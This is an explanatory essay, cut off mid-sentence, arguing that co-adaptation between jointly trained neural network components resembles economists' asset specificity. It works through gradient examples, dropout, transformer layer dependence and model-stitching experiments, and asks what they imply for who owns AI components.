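# Co-adaptation of Jointly Trained Neural Components as a Form of Asset Specificity

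## What are asset specificity and co-adaptation?

Co-adaptation is the mutual dependence that the components of an AI system acquire when engineers train them together. A component is any part that someone could replace separately, such as a block of layers, a whole model, or the software around a model. Asset specificity is an economic term for how much more an investment is worth in one relationship than in its next best use. In both cases, something fits one partner and loses value with others. Economists use asset specificity to explain why firms own some of their suppliers and buy from the rest. If co-adaptation is a form of asset specificity, the same theory may help predict who will own the parts of AI systems and whether anyone can trade AI capabilities as interchangeable services.

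### Why firms own some of their suppliers

The economic idea of asset specificity starts from the question of why firms use managers if the market can organise production. Economists in the 1930s thought prices coordinated the economy by drawing labour and capital to the uses where they earned more. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Ronald Coase (1937) pointed out that this description fails inside a company, where a workman moves from department Y to department X because a manager orders him to, not because of a change in relative prices.

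Coase answered that using the market has costs. Buyers have to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. If they want a supply that runs for years, they also have to describe the work before they can know exactly what they will need. A firm replaces many such contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Economists now call the costs this saves "transaction costs."

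Transaction costs alone explain too much. In the Nobel lecture *Transaction Cost Economics*, Oliver Williamson (2009) recalled that economists could find some transaction cost to account for any arrangement after the fact. Williamson's contribution was to identify which transactions cost too much to govern by market contract, which depends mainly on whether the assets behind a transaction are generic or specific.

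A die cut for one car maker is a specific asset. The die is a heavy tool with the exact shape of a body panel, and a press drives sheet steel against it to make the panel. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, use the example of dies for Ford, with the Mustang as the car. The die is valuable while Ford buys the panels, but no other car maker wants Mustang panels, so without Ford the die is worth little more than its steel. A standard press is a generic asset because it can stamp parts for another company when fitted with a different die.

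In the theory of the firm, an asset is specific when its value depends on a particular partner, which is different from being specialised for one use. Peter Klein (2007), in *Plasticity and Asset Specificity*, imagines a machine that can make only one kind of screw. The machine is specialised, but if plenty of customers want that screw, its value does not depend on any one of them, so it is not a specific asset in this sense.

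A specific asset can also be a location or a skill. Williamson (1981), in *The Economics of Organization*, distinguished site specificity (as when two stages of production stand side by side to save on transport), physical specificity (like that of the die), and human specificity (which people acquire by learning on the job). For example, a clerk's knowledge of one firm's filing system may be worth nothing anywhere else, whereas the clerk's typing speed is worth the same to any employer.

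An asset's quasi-rent is its value in its present use minus its value in the next best use. Nearly all of the Mustang die's value is quasi-rent. Once an independent owner has paid for the die, that money is gone, and the owner would do better to go on stamping at any price above operating cost than to stop. Ford could therefore demand cheaper panels. The owner could also demand a higher price, because Ford would lose production while it looked for another supplier. Economists call either move hold-up, which means that one party uses the other's specific investment to demand better terms after that investment has been made. Benjamin Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, stresses that hold-up requires no deceit. It is enough that something happens that the contract did not cover and that concern for reputation is too weak to stop one side from taking advantage.

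This problem can arise even in a market that starts out competitive. Many toolmakers might bid for the Mustang work, and competition among them would protect Ford. But once one of them has cut the die, Ford has only one supplier for it and the supplier has only one customer. Klein, Crawford and Alchian argue that both may hesitate to pay for the die at all because they foresee this. Williamson concluded that simple market contracts usually work well for generic assets. As assets become more specific, and as events arise that no contract covers, the advantage shifts towards putting both stages of production inside one firm, where a common boss can settle disputes.

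### An encoder and a classifier

A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple function to the results, and passes the new list to the next layer.

Suppose a system that sorts photographs into ten kinds of animal has two components. The image encoder is a stack of layers that turns the pixels of a photograph $x$ into a list of 512 numbers, $z = E(x)$. The classifier is a single layer that turns those numbers into ten scores, $s = Wz$, one for each kind of animal, where $W$ is a 10 × 512 table of weights. The highest score gives the system's answer.

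The list $z$ is a representation, the pattern of numbers a given layer of a network uses to encode an input. *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks* (2018) describes the usual progression from low-level features in the initial layers, such as edges and patches of colour, to high-level features near the end. In $z$, which comes late in the network, some of the 512 numbers may be higher when the animal in a photograph has stripes or hooves.

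The weights start out random, and so do the answers. To improve them, engineers run photographs with known labels through the system and compute a loss, a number that is large when the correct animal gets a low score. They then compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Every weight $w$ moves a small step in the direction that reduces the loss $L$:

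$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Gradient training consists of repeating this a very large number of times.

Joint training means training two or more components on a shared objective, so that each adjusts in the presence of the others. Here the objective is the loss on animal labels. The gradient for the encoder's weights passes through $W$, so whether a change to the encoder reduces the loss depends on the classifier's current weights. The gradient for $W$ also depends on $z$. The loss is the same whether number 40 or number 300 in the list rises for stripes, as long as the classifier has suitable weights in the matching position. The two components therefore have to settle on one of many possible arrangements, and it may not work with any other classifier.

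Engineers can also train one component while freezing the other, which means holding its weights fixed. For example, they might freeze the encoder and train a new classifier on top of it. In fine-tuning, they start with weights from earlier training and train them further, usually on a smaller set of examples. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Deep Representations* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2019) describes the common practice of fine-tuning networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When the encoder is frozen, the new classifier comes to depend on it, but the encoder doesn't change and stays just as useful to everybody else. Fine-tuning both together means that each can come to depend on the other.

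Machine-learning researchers first applied the word co-adaptation on a smaller scale, to the units inside one network. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, Hinton and colleagues (2012) used it for a feature detector (a unit that responds to some pattern) that is "only helpful in the context of several other specific feature detectors". *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning* (2018) describes the desirable opposite as a feature that is good in many contexts. This contrast is close to the economist's distinction between specific and generic assets, though neither work is about economics. Among Williamson's examples, the filing system is probably a better match for the classifier than the die is, because the classifier's 5,120 weights amount to knowledge of where one particular encoder puts things, acquired through something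 like learning on the job.

### The argument in four premises

The claim that joins the two vocabularies runs as follows:

1. Joint training creates mutual dependence between components.
2. That dependence lowers a component's value elsewhere, with any other partner.
3. The loss of value elsewhere makes it costly to exchange the component on a market.
4. Costly exchange favours integration.

The steps are separate, and somebody could accept one and reject the next.

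A component's dependence on its partner does not establish how much value it would lose by moving. If an engineer connects the animal encoder to a classifier from another laboratory, the answers may turn to nonsense. But if a small trained layer between the two, an adapter, restores the accuracy for a few dollars' worth of computing, the encoder has lost only those few dollars of value. Quasi-rent is a sum of money, so estimating it from accuracy straight after a swap requires calculating the cost of the cheapest available repair. Like Peter Klein's screw machine, an encoder can also be specific to a use without being specific to one user. An encoder that works only on X-rays is not specific to any one hospital if fifty hospitals run classifiers that accept its output.

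Lost value leads to costly exchange only when people are involved. Hold-up requires two parties with separate interests, an incomplete contract between them, and money that one party has spent and cannot recover elsewhere. If a single laboratory trained both the encoder and the classifier for its own use, there is no second party that could demand better terms, however co-adapted the two components are.

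Costly exchange between firms favours integration only if integration would cost less, since firms have costs of their own. Ellingsen and Miettinen (2025), in *Markets, Contracts, or Firms?*, turned Williamson's verbal argument into a formal model in which the drawback of ownership is that a boss can misuse authority. In their model, the buyer owns the asset and employs the supplier only if the asset is both expensive and highly specific to the relationship. Even then, a merger may not be necessary. Williamson noted in 1981 that a buyer can own the dies, put the stamping work out to bid, and ship the dies to whoever wins. According to Benjamin Klein, General Motors owned the dies for its car bodies while an outside firm, Fisher Body, made the bodies.

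### Technical integration and ownership integration

The word "integration" in the last premise can mean two things. Technical integration is building capabilities as one jointly trained system, whoever owns its parts. Ownership integration is bringing components under one firm's ownership, whether or not anyone trains them jointly. People arguing about AI often switch from one meaning to the other.

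Economists had the same problem explaining why one company would own successive stages of steelmaking. Joe Bain, a leading scholar of industrial organisation, held that a physical or technical link between stages justified vertical integration, meaning common ownership of those stages. Iron and steel making was the standard example, because putting the rolling mill next to the blast furnace saves heat. Williamson, in *Microanalytic Business History*, answered that the furnace and mill are still separable, so two companies could own them and trade the metal under contract. Saving heat is a reason to build the plants next to each other, but to justify a single owner, one has to show that two owners would find it hard to agree, or to adapt when circumstances changed.

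Joint training and common ownership are likewise separable for the encoder and classifier. Two companies could train them jointly without merging. For each photograph, the encoder's owner would send $z$ and the classifier's owner would return the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$, without either showing the other its weights. Conversely, one company could own both and train them separately, to a fixed format that lets it replace either. The premises about dependence and lost value concern technical integration, and the argument needs hold-up to reach a conclusion about ownership. Going directly from "these parts work best when trained together" to "one company will own them all" omits this step, which Williamson's theory was meant to supply.

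Ownership may also influence technology. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson described asset specificity as a design variable, since a supplier can redesign a product to be less specific if it accepts somewhat worse performance. A company that fears dependence on an outside classifier might therefore accept a slightly worse encoder that works with several classifiers, while one that owns both components has less reason to give up that performance.

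The distinction matters for the AI services model, Eric Drexler's proposal that many task-focused systems, rather than one all-purpose agent, supply general AI capability. The proposal is compatible with a single firm owning every service, but it would be harder to defend if the best capabilities came only from components trained together. Whether they do is disputed.

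## How does joint training make the parts of a network depend on one another?

In joint training, as with the animal encoder and classifier, each component's gradient depends on the other's current state. The chain rule of calculus gives the exact form:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = W^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial s}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\,z^{\top}$$

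A photograph of a zebra trains the encoder to raise number 40 if $W$ gives that number a positive weight in the zebra score, and to lower it if the weight is negative. The classifier's weights, in turn, change most where the encoder's output is already large.

A network with one weight in each half shows how joint training makes the halves depend on each other. The first half multiplies the input $x$ by $w_1$, the second multiplies the result by $w_2$, and the output should equal $x$. With the loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_2w_1x - x)^2$, the gradient for $w_1$ is $(w_2w_1x - x)\,w_2x$. Let $x = 1$ and let $w_1$ start at 0. If $w_2$ starts at 0.5, the gradient is −0.5 and training raises $w_1$. If $w_2$ starts at −0.5, the gradient is 0.5 and training lowers $w_1$. With small steps, the first run ends near $w_1 = 0.94$ and $w_2 = 1.06$, and the second near $w_1 = -0.94$ and $w_2 = -1.06$. The task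 favours neither sign, so the starting value of $w_2$ determines which one the weights take. Both networks do the task perfectly, but the first half of one joined to the second half of the other gives $-x$.

### Coordinate mismatch

The flipped sign is a small case of coordinate mismatch, in which two networks encode much the same information along different axes. With two hidden units there are far more ways for it to happen. Take a network with no nonlinear function between its layers, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $R$ (one whose effect another matrix, $R^{-1}$, can undo),

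$$W_2W_1 = (W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)$$

Suppose network A passes its two inputs straight through and then computes their sum and difference, and network B is the same network after a change of coordinates by $R$:

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad R = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

$$RW_1 = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\2&-3\end{pmatrix}$$

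For the input (3, 1), the four ways of combining the layers give these results:

| First layer | Second layer | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (3, 1) | (4, 2) |
| B | B | (7, 4) | (4, 2) |
| A | B | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| B | A | (7, 4) | (11, 3) |

A and B give the same output for every possible input, yet both exchanges fail. A's hidden values still contain all the information that B's second layer needs. Multiplying A's hidden values (3, 1) by $R$ gives (7, 4), from which B's second layer computes the right answer. In this example, an adapter made of the four numbers in $R$ repairs the swap completely.

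A and B have the same loss, so minimizing the loss does not favor either. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, in linear networks with invertible weights, a continuous path of zero loss connects any two perfect solutions if one may first reorder the hidden units.

Practical networks have a nonlinear function between layers, so most choices of $R$ change the output. Reordering the units still leaves it unchanged, because the usual nonlinear functions act on each number separately. If $P$ is a permutation matrix, which only shuffles a list, then replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\top}$ gives the same network with its units in a different order. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such orderings for a network with three layers of 512 units.

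They also tried to undo the shuffling by training two networks of the same design from different random starts and reordering the units of one to bring it as close as possible to the other. One method pairs units that respond alike to the same data. Another pairs units with similar weights, which needs no data and takes seconds. To check the match, they mixed the two sets of weights in varying proportions and measured the barrier, which is how far the mixture's loss rises above the average loss of the two originals. Mixing without reordering gave poor networks. After reordering, the barrier vanished for networks trained on handwritten digits and for sufficiently wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It fell by 67% on ImageNet and remained for narrow networks.

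Mixing two networks' weights differs from exchanging their halves, but a mixture probably works only if units in the same position do roughly the same job in both networks, and in that case the halves should be roughly exchangeable too. The barriers that remained could mean that the search missed a good ordering, or that the networks differ in more than the order of their units. Ainsworth and colleagues suspected that more general linear relationships were involved.

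That suspicion seems to have been right for transformers, the design behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After a suitable rewriting of the weights, the step that normalises this list depends on its overall size and not on the direction of the axes, so one can rotate the whole stream without changing what the model computes. Inside the attention heads, which move information between words, one can apply any invertible matrix, provided the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate. When Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, allowed for these symmetries as well as reordering, they found paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers, and between independently trained GPT-2 language models, where reordering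 alone had left barriers. Much of the apparent difference between separately trained networks is therefore probably a difference of coordinates, which is relatively easy to repair.

### Division of work

Two networks can also split a computation at different points, and then relabelling is not enough. Suppose each must detect whether exactly one of two photographs shows a cat. In network C, the early half outputs two numbers, $a$ and $b$, each 1 if the corresponding photograph shows a cat and 0 otherwise, and the late half compares them. In network D, the early half makes the comparison and outputs a single number, $c$, and the late half outputs yes if $c$ is above 0.5.

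If a linear adapter joins C's early half to D's late half, it can output only $\alpha a + \beta b + \gamma$. The output must be above 0.5 for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), so those two outputs must sum to more than 1. It must be 0.5 or less for (0, 0) and (1, 1), so those two must sum to at most 1. But both sums equal $\alpha + \beta + 2\gamma$, so no linear adapter works. In this pairing, neither half compares the inputs. An adapter with a nonlinear layer could compare them, but it would then be doing part of the component's job as well as translating.

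The opposite swap is easy to repair. D's early half has already made the comparison, so C's late half gives the right answer every time if an adapter passes it the pair $(c, 0)$. How hard a swap is to repair can thus depend on its direction. It can also depend on the new partner's task, since a late half that had to identify *which* photograph shows the cat could get nothing useful from $c$.

Separately trained networks presumably differ in the coordinates they use and, to some extent, in how they divide work among their parts. Stitching experiments, which join halves of trained networks through a small connecting layer, give a rough idea of the relative size of these two differences.

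### Freezing the lower layers and retraining the rest

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) reported the classic experiment on co-adaptation between layers. They wanted to learn which layers of an image classifier are general enough to reuse on another task. They randomly split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs each, and trained an eight-layer network on each set. These base networks chose the right class 62.5% of the time.

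They then cut the networks after layer $n$, for every $n$ from 1 to 7. For the transfer test, they copied the first $n$ layers of the network trained on A, froze them, and trained the layers above on B from random weights. If accuracy fell short of the base network's, the copied features might be too specific to the classes in A. But the cut itself might also lower accuracy, so as a control they copied the first $n$ layers of the network trained on B, froze them, and retrained the layers above on B from random weights.

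The control matched the base network's accuracy when the cut came after layer 1 or 2. Its accuracy was lower for cuts after layers 3 to 6, with the largest drops at layers 4 and 5. At layers 6 and 7, it was nearly back to the base network's level.

The control rules out the other explanations. The task and the photographs were the same, so the frozen features could not be unsuited to them. Good upper layers for exactly these features existed, because the original ones had reached 62.5%. Coordinate mismatch cannot be responsible either, since the new upper layers started from random weights and could adapt to whatever axes the frozen layers used. The remaining explanation is a difficulty in training. Gradient descent had found a good solution when it trained both halves together, but it failed to find an equally good one when the lower half was frozen. Yosinski and colleagues called this "fragile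 co-adaptation". They suggested that cuts near the top do little harm because only one or two layers are left to relearn.

Using the control as a baseline, they divided the losses in the transfer test between two causes. Most of the loss came from splitting co-adapted layers at layers 3 to 5, and from features that were too specific to the old classes at layers 6 and 7. The second effect grew when they put man-made objects in one set and natural ones in the other. With all seven lower layers frozen, the drop was 25%, compared with 8% for the random split.

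When the copied layers were trained along with the new ones, the loss in the control disappeared. Networks that had started with layers from the other set of classes even did better than the base network, by 1.6% on average. So the dependence was real, but retraining both sides of the cut could overcome it. If other users' components also rely on the lower layers, however, fine-tuning changes those layers and the components no longer fit them.

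This evidence comes from one network design and one training recipe. Each training run took nine and a half days on the hardware of the time, so the experiment included only a few networks for each cut. It also concerns a demanding kind of repair, in which the whole upper part must be retrained from scratch, whereas a buyer who already has a trained upper half faces a different problem.

### Dropout

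Two years earlier, *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* had proposed a way to keep units from depending on one another. The method, dropout, switches off each hidden unit with probability one half every time the network processes a training example. If a unit is useful only when certain others are on, those others will often be off, so training favours units that are useful in many combinations. After training, all the units stay on, with their outgoing weights halved to compensate.

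On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, dropout cut an ordinary network's errors from 160 to about 130, and to about 110 when it also removed some of the input pixels. On a version of ImageNet, it cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. The direct evidence that it did so by reducing co-adaptation was weaker. Hinton and his co-authors showed samples of first-layer features and observed that those learned with dropout were simpler and looked like pen strokes. They also offered another explanation for the gains, that dropout amounts to training a huge number of overlapping networks and averaging their predictions.

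*Understanding Dropout as an Optimization Trick* (2018) complained that later researchers often took the co-adaptation account for granted, and argued that part of dropout's benefit came from easier optimisation. Helmbold and Long (2016) raised a sharper objection in *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, where they proved that dropout can *create* something like co-adaptation. They used a simple task in which the answer is 0 when every input is 0, and 1 when every input is 1. Positive weights fit this perfectly, yet they showed that with more than 18 inputs and wide enough layers, every network that minimises the dropout loss has some negative weights.

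Dropout makes the number of active inputs fluctuate, and negative weights can cancel the fluctuation. The proof uses a group of hidden units in which each unit is active only if its own input is present and all earlier inputs are missing. Exactly one unit in the group is therefore active unless dropout removes every input. This keeps the total steady, but only because the units work as a set.

More recent theory gives the original explanation some support. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, derived exact equations for training a two-layer network on noisy labels. Without dropout, the hidden units learn from the same examples at the same time and pick up similar errors, which add up in the output. With dropout, they sometimes train separately, so their errors are less alike and partly cancel. The optimal amount of dropout increases with the noise in the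 labels. However, the original idea was that one unit relies on another to correct its mistakes, which is not quite the same as two units sharing an error.

Dropout does not address coordinate mismatch. It treats all the units in a layer alike, so a network does equally well under dropout with its units in a different order. Two networks trained with dropout may therefore order their units differently, and they can still fail if their halves are swapped.

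Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using dropout, which discourages units from depending on one another. BERT (2018) and GPT-2 (2019) dropped 10% of units, but reports on more recent open models such as LLaMA mention no dropout. In *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) trained BERT and two sizes of another model, Pythia, with and without dropout, and the versions without it did better on every measure of capability. Language models are typically trained on each piece of text only once, so they have little opportunity to memorise it, and dropout has little overfitting to prevent. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reconsiders a variant that drops whole layers, which can make a model tolerate the loss of some of them.

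### Co-adaptation in transformers

Work from 2026 suggests that the layers of transformers do come to depend on one another. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this directly. If $h$ is the residual stream before layer $i$, that layer adds $g_i(h)$ to it, and a later layer $j$ then adds $g_j(h + g_i(h))$. Without layer $i$, it would have added $g_j(h)$. The difference,

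$$\delta_{ij} = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

is the part of layer $j$'s contribution that exists only because layer $i$ came first. For larger groups of layers, they subtracted everything that smaller groups could account for, which leaves what the layers produce only when all of them are present. They compared the size of this joint part with the size of the last layer's whole contribution.

The ratio rose during training in all seven models they studied, for groups of every size from two to six adjacent layers. In the largest Pythia model, with 6.9 billion weights, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because the joint part can be larger than the contribution it belongs to. They then deleted the joint part while the model ran and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. For groups of three layers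 in the same model, perplexity rose by a factor of 809, compared with 2.0 when they deleted a random quantity of equal size. Deleting the joint part did more damage in every comparison, though in another model, Amber, the factors were only 1.8 and 1.05.

Dependence also varies within a single model. When Kim and Lim removed four late layers from the large Pythia model, its perplexity rose from 19.3 to 38.8. Removing four early layers instead raised it above 8,000. These figures are for layers removed without replacement, so they don't measure how well a substitute would do. Any network that builds later steps on earlier ones will also show some dependence of this kind.

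*A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (Touchent and de la Clergerie, 2026) tested whether layers from one copy of a model could replace those in another. Both copies started from the same 22-layer language model and continued training on French biomedical text. The first learned throughout by filling in hidden words. The second spent most of its training predicting the next word, then returned briefly to hidden words. On a task of classifying clinical cases, the second scored 39.9 out of 100 and the first 32.8. The improvement depended on the eight lowest layers, since it largely disappeared, across eight tasks, when the researchers froze those layers during the next-word phase. Yet when they moved those eight layers from the second copy into the first, it scored 31.9, lower than either original. The most successful transplant, of the middle layers, recovered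 35% of the gap.

They attribute the failure to a mismatch with layers that had co-adapted under the other kind of training. This is plausible, and a wholesale shuffling of units is an unlikely cause because both models started from the same weights. But they fitted no adapter between the old and new layers, so drifting coordinates could explain the result as easily as a different division of work. The result also comes from only three runs of one task, and the drop below the weaker model was less than one point.

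An older paper, *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020), provides some contrary evidence. It describes replacing any one of BERT's twelve layers with random weights and then fine-tuning the model on each of three language tasks. Which layer was replaced made little difference, except that replacing the first one hurt performance on one of the tasks. The layers may have held redundant information, or the neighbouring layers may have constrained the new one enough to make it easy to train. In either case, the repair, like the one that worked in 2014, involved retraining the neighbouring layers along with the new one, which requires access to their weights.

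## What happens when a part of one trained network is put into another?

Yosinski and colleagues discarded the upper layers of a network and trained new ones from scratch. People who want to swap a component usually already have both halves, each trained as part of a different network. Connecting the halves directly almost always fails. Model stitching, which places a small trained layer between them, usually recovers nearly all of the accuracy in image classifiers but has so far recovered less in language models.

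### The stitching penalty

Take two trained networks, A and B, and freeze both. Let $r$ be the early layers of B, which turn an input into a representation, and let $A_{\text{late}}$ be the layers of A above the cut. A connecting layer $s$ goes between them, and training may change only $s$. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) defined the stitching penalty as

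$$\inf_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L(A_{\text{late}} \circ s \circ r) - L(A)$$

The circles mean that each function takes the output of the one to its right. The infimum is the lowest loss that any connecting layer in the permitted family $\mathcal{S}$ can reach or approach, and $L(A)$ is the loss of the original network. A penalty of zero means that A's late layers work as well with B's early layers, connected through $s$, as they did with A's own. A negative penalty means that they work better. Researchers can't compute the infimum exactly, so they train $s$ by gradient descent and measure the loss on separate test data. Training may miss the best $s$, so the measured penalty tends to overestimate the true one.

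The usual choice for $\mathcal{S}$ is the family of affine maps, $s(z) = Mz + b$. For the animal encoder, which has 512 outputs, $M$ and $b$ together contain 262,656 numbers. In a convolutional network, which keeps a grid of positions across the image, the stitch applies the same small map at every position. In a transformer, it applies the same map to every token (a word or piece of a word). The stitch can therefore combine features within a single position or token, but not across them.

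The family has to be weak because the stitch should only translate between the two networks. If $\mathcal{S}$ contained deep networks, $s$ could learn the whole task from any $r$ that preserved the image, and the penalty would be close to zero whatever B had learned. To check that their stitches were weak enough, Bansal and colleagues also stitched the early layers of an untrained network, with random weights, to the late layers of a trained one. The penalty was high when the cut came late in the network but low when it came after the first few layers, probably because a few random layers still pass on most of the image. So a low penalty close to the input is not strong evidence that two networks have learned similar things.

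Stitching lies between two simpler ways of joining the networks. Plugging B's layers in directly, with no $s$, usually fails because the two networks' coordinates don't match. Fine-tuning lets $A_{\text{late}}$ change as well, which can hide the difference between good and useless early layers. Bansal and colleagues found that retraining the upper part of a 164-layer network on top of frozen early layers could give similar results whether those early layers were trained or random.

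### Image classifiers

The first stitching experiments came from Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They started with AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three others, which picked the wrong class for 43% of ImageNet photographs. They replaced its early layers with those of three networks of similar design. One had also learned from ImageNet, one from Places (a collection of photographs of scenes), and one from both. With no stitch, the error was above 99%, about the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. With a linear stitch trained on ImageNet, the errors were as follows:

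| Cut after convolutional layer | Early layers from ImageNet | From both | From Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

When the new early layers came from a network trained on ImageNet, only the partner had changed, and accuracy fell by at most 7 percentage points. Layers from a network trained on Places had also learned a different task, and accuracy fell by 22 points at the deepest cut. Most of that larger loss is probably due to specificity to a use rather than to a partner, because layers specialised for scenes would be a handicap with any partner that had to classify ImageNet objects.

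Two groups returned to the method independently in 2021. Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, compared two ways of finding the stitch. In direct matching, one runs the same images through both networks and picks the matrix that brings the sender's activations closest to the receiver's:

$$\min_M \lVert XM - Y \rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $X$ is the sender's representation of one image, and the same row of $Y$ is the receiver's representation of that image. Fitting the stitch to map $X$ to $Y$ is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution. Task-loss matching trains the stitch by gradient descent so that the whole stitched network gives the right answers, or the same answers as the receiver.

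They tried both methods on three convolutional designs, joining networks that differed only in their random starts. For one design, ResNet-20, task-loss matching recovered nearly all the accuracy at most cuts. The worst cut, after the first convolutional layer, still reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy. Direct matching worked well at many layers, but accuracy collapsed at several others. Least squares weights errors in all directions equally, whereas the receiver's later layers may be very sensitive to errors in some directions and almost unaffected by errors in others.

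Two other results from Csiszárik and colleagues fit with the weight-mixing experiments of Ainsworth and colleagues. Wider networks were easier to stitch, just as they were easier to mix. Direct matching failed badly when 80 to 90% of the entries of $M$ were forced to be zero, although task-loss matching did better. If the two networks had differed only in the order of their units, a matrix with a single nonzero entry in each row would have been enough.

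Bansal and colleagues tested whether networks that perform well have similar internal representations or each develop different ones. They trained pairs of networks from different random starts on CIFAR-10, using several designs, including a 164-layer network and a vision transformer, and stitched each pair together at different layers in turn. The error rose by up to about 3%. The result was similar for networks trained on entirely separate sets of photographs. On ImageNet, they stitched networks trained on labels to self-supervised ones, which learn their representations from unlabelled photographs, and the error rose by up to about 5%.

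Some swaps had a negative penalty, meaning that they improved the receiving network. A network trained on 10,000 photographs improved when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. Layers from a wide network also improved a narrow one, though the reverse swap made the wide one worse. A network can thus work better with another network's component than with the one it was trained with. Even the early layers of a network trained only to tell animals from objects worked about as well in a ten-class classifier as the classifier's own.

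Yosinski and colleagues found "fragile co-adaptation" in the middle of their network, which seems to conflict with the stitching results, but they had to train new upper layers from scratch. Stitching uses good upper layers that already exist, so training has to find only the translation between the two parts. The networks used in the later stitching work also had different designs, most with shortcut connections around each block of layers, which may have made them easier to cut.

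All of these networks were fairly small, and most pairs had learned from the same kind of photographs. In *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stitched large vision models that differed in both data and training objective. DINOv2 learned from images alone and SigLIP 2 from images with text, and both have 24 layers. They joined the first two layers of DINOv2 to the rest of SigLIP 2 and trained the stitch to classify satellite photographs. The combined model's accuracy was only 25.1%, while a linear classifier on each intact model reached 46.7% for DINOv2 and 53.5% for SigLIP 2.

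The fault was mostly in how they had trained the stitch. The task gives only a weak training signal, which has to travel back through 22 frozen layers to reach the stitch. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they trained the stitch first to reproduce SigLIP 2's final output and then on the task. However, their stitch was more powerful than usual, with two layers and a nonlinear function between them. A linear stitch reached only 26.1% at this cut, but 50.3% in the opposite direction, with SigLIP 2 first. At cuts near the end of the network, the linear stitch came within about two percentage points of the nonlinear one in both directions.

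A stitch trained on satellite photographs may also learn something about the photographs themselves. To control for this, Mai and colleagues inserted the same kind of layer at the same position in each original model, leaving the model's own layers unchanged. With the added layer after layer 22, DINOv2 scored 69.9% and SigLIP 2 scored 68.9%, while the two stitched combinations did better, at 71.8% and 72.2%. The exception was CLIP, an older and weaker model. When CLIP supplied the early layers, a stronger model's late layers could not make up for what CLIP's layers had lost.

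### Stitches that succeed too easily

These results suggest that separately trained networks contain much the same information, represented in different coordinates. But a stitch can also succeed without this similarity. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) trained 16 small networks on CIFAR-10 and stitched every block of every network to every block of every other. They found that accuracy remained high when they fed a layer's output into almost any earlier layer of the receiving network, even when the output had passed through most of one network and entered near the start of another. They had expected each layer to be compatible with the corresponding layer of the other network, and perhaps with one or two neighbours.

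Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Perhaps the stitch only has to pass on the identity of the class, which later layers still contain. Or perhaps the stitch was "hacking" the receiver by producing activations that were unlike its normal ones but still led to the right answer. They tested the hacking explanation by measuring how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's usual ones. The distance was typically larger than for a stitch trained to match those activations directly, but by less than they had predicted, and they did not consider the matter settled.

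Balogh and Jelasity (2024) ran a simpler check in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*. For each layer of a network, they looked for the most similar layer in the same network, which should be the layer itself. Direct matching identified the correct layer every time. Task-loss matching did so 64% of the time for one design and 24% for another, even though its training started from the direct match. They argue that training on the task pushes activations outside the range the receiver normally produces, which is close to the hacking explanation.

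*Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) went further and removed the shared information altogether. The researchers trained one network to name the colour of a plain patch and another to read grey handwritten digits, which it did with 99.0% accuracy. They then stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's late layers, using only plain patches and assigning each colour to a digit. The combination was 100% accurate wherever they cut the networks, although none of the images contained a digit. The stitch also worked when they replaced the colour network's early layers with random numbers arranged in ten clusters.

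Linear algebra explains why this is possible. Suppose the sender puts its ten classes in tight clusters with centres $m_1, \dots, m_{10}$. If those centres are linearly independent, as ten random vectors in a space of 512 dimensions almost certainly are, then for any ten target vectors $t_1, \dots, t_{10}$ there is a matrix $M$ such that

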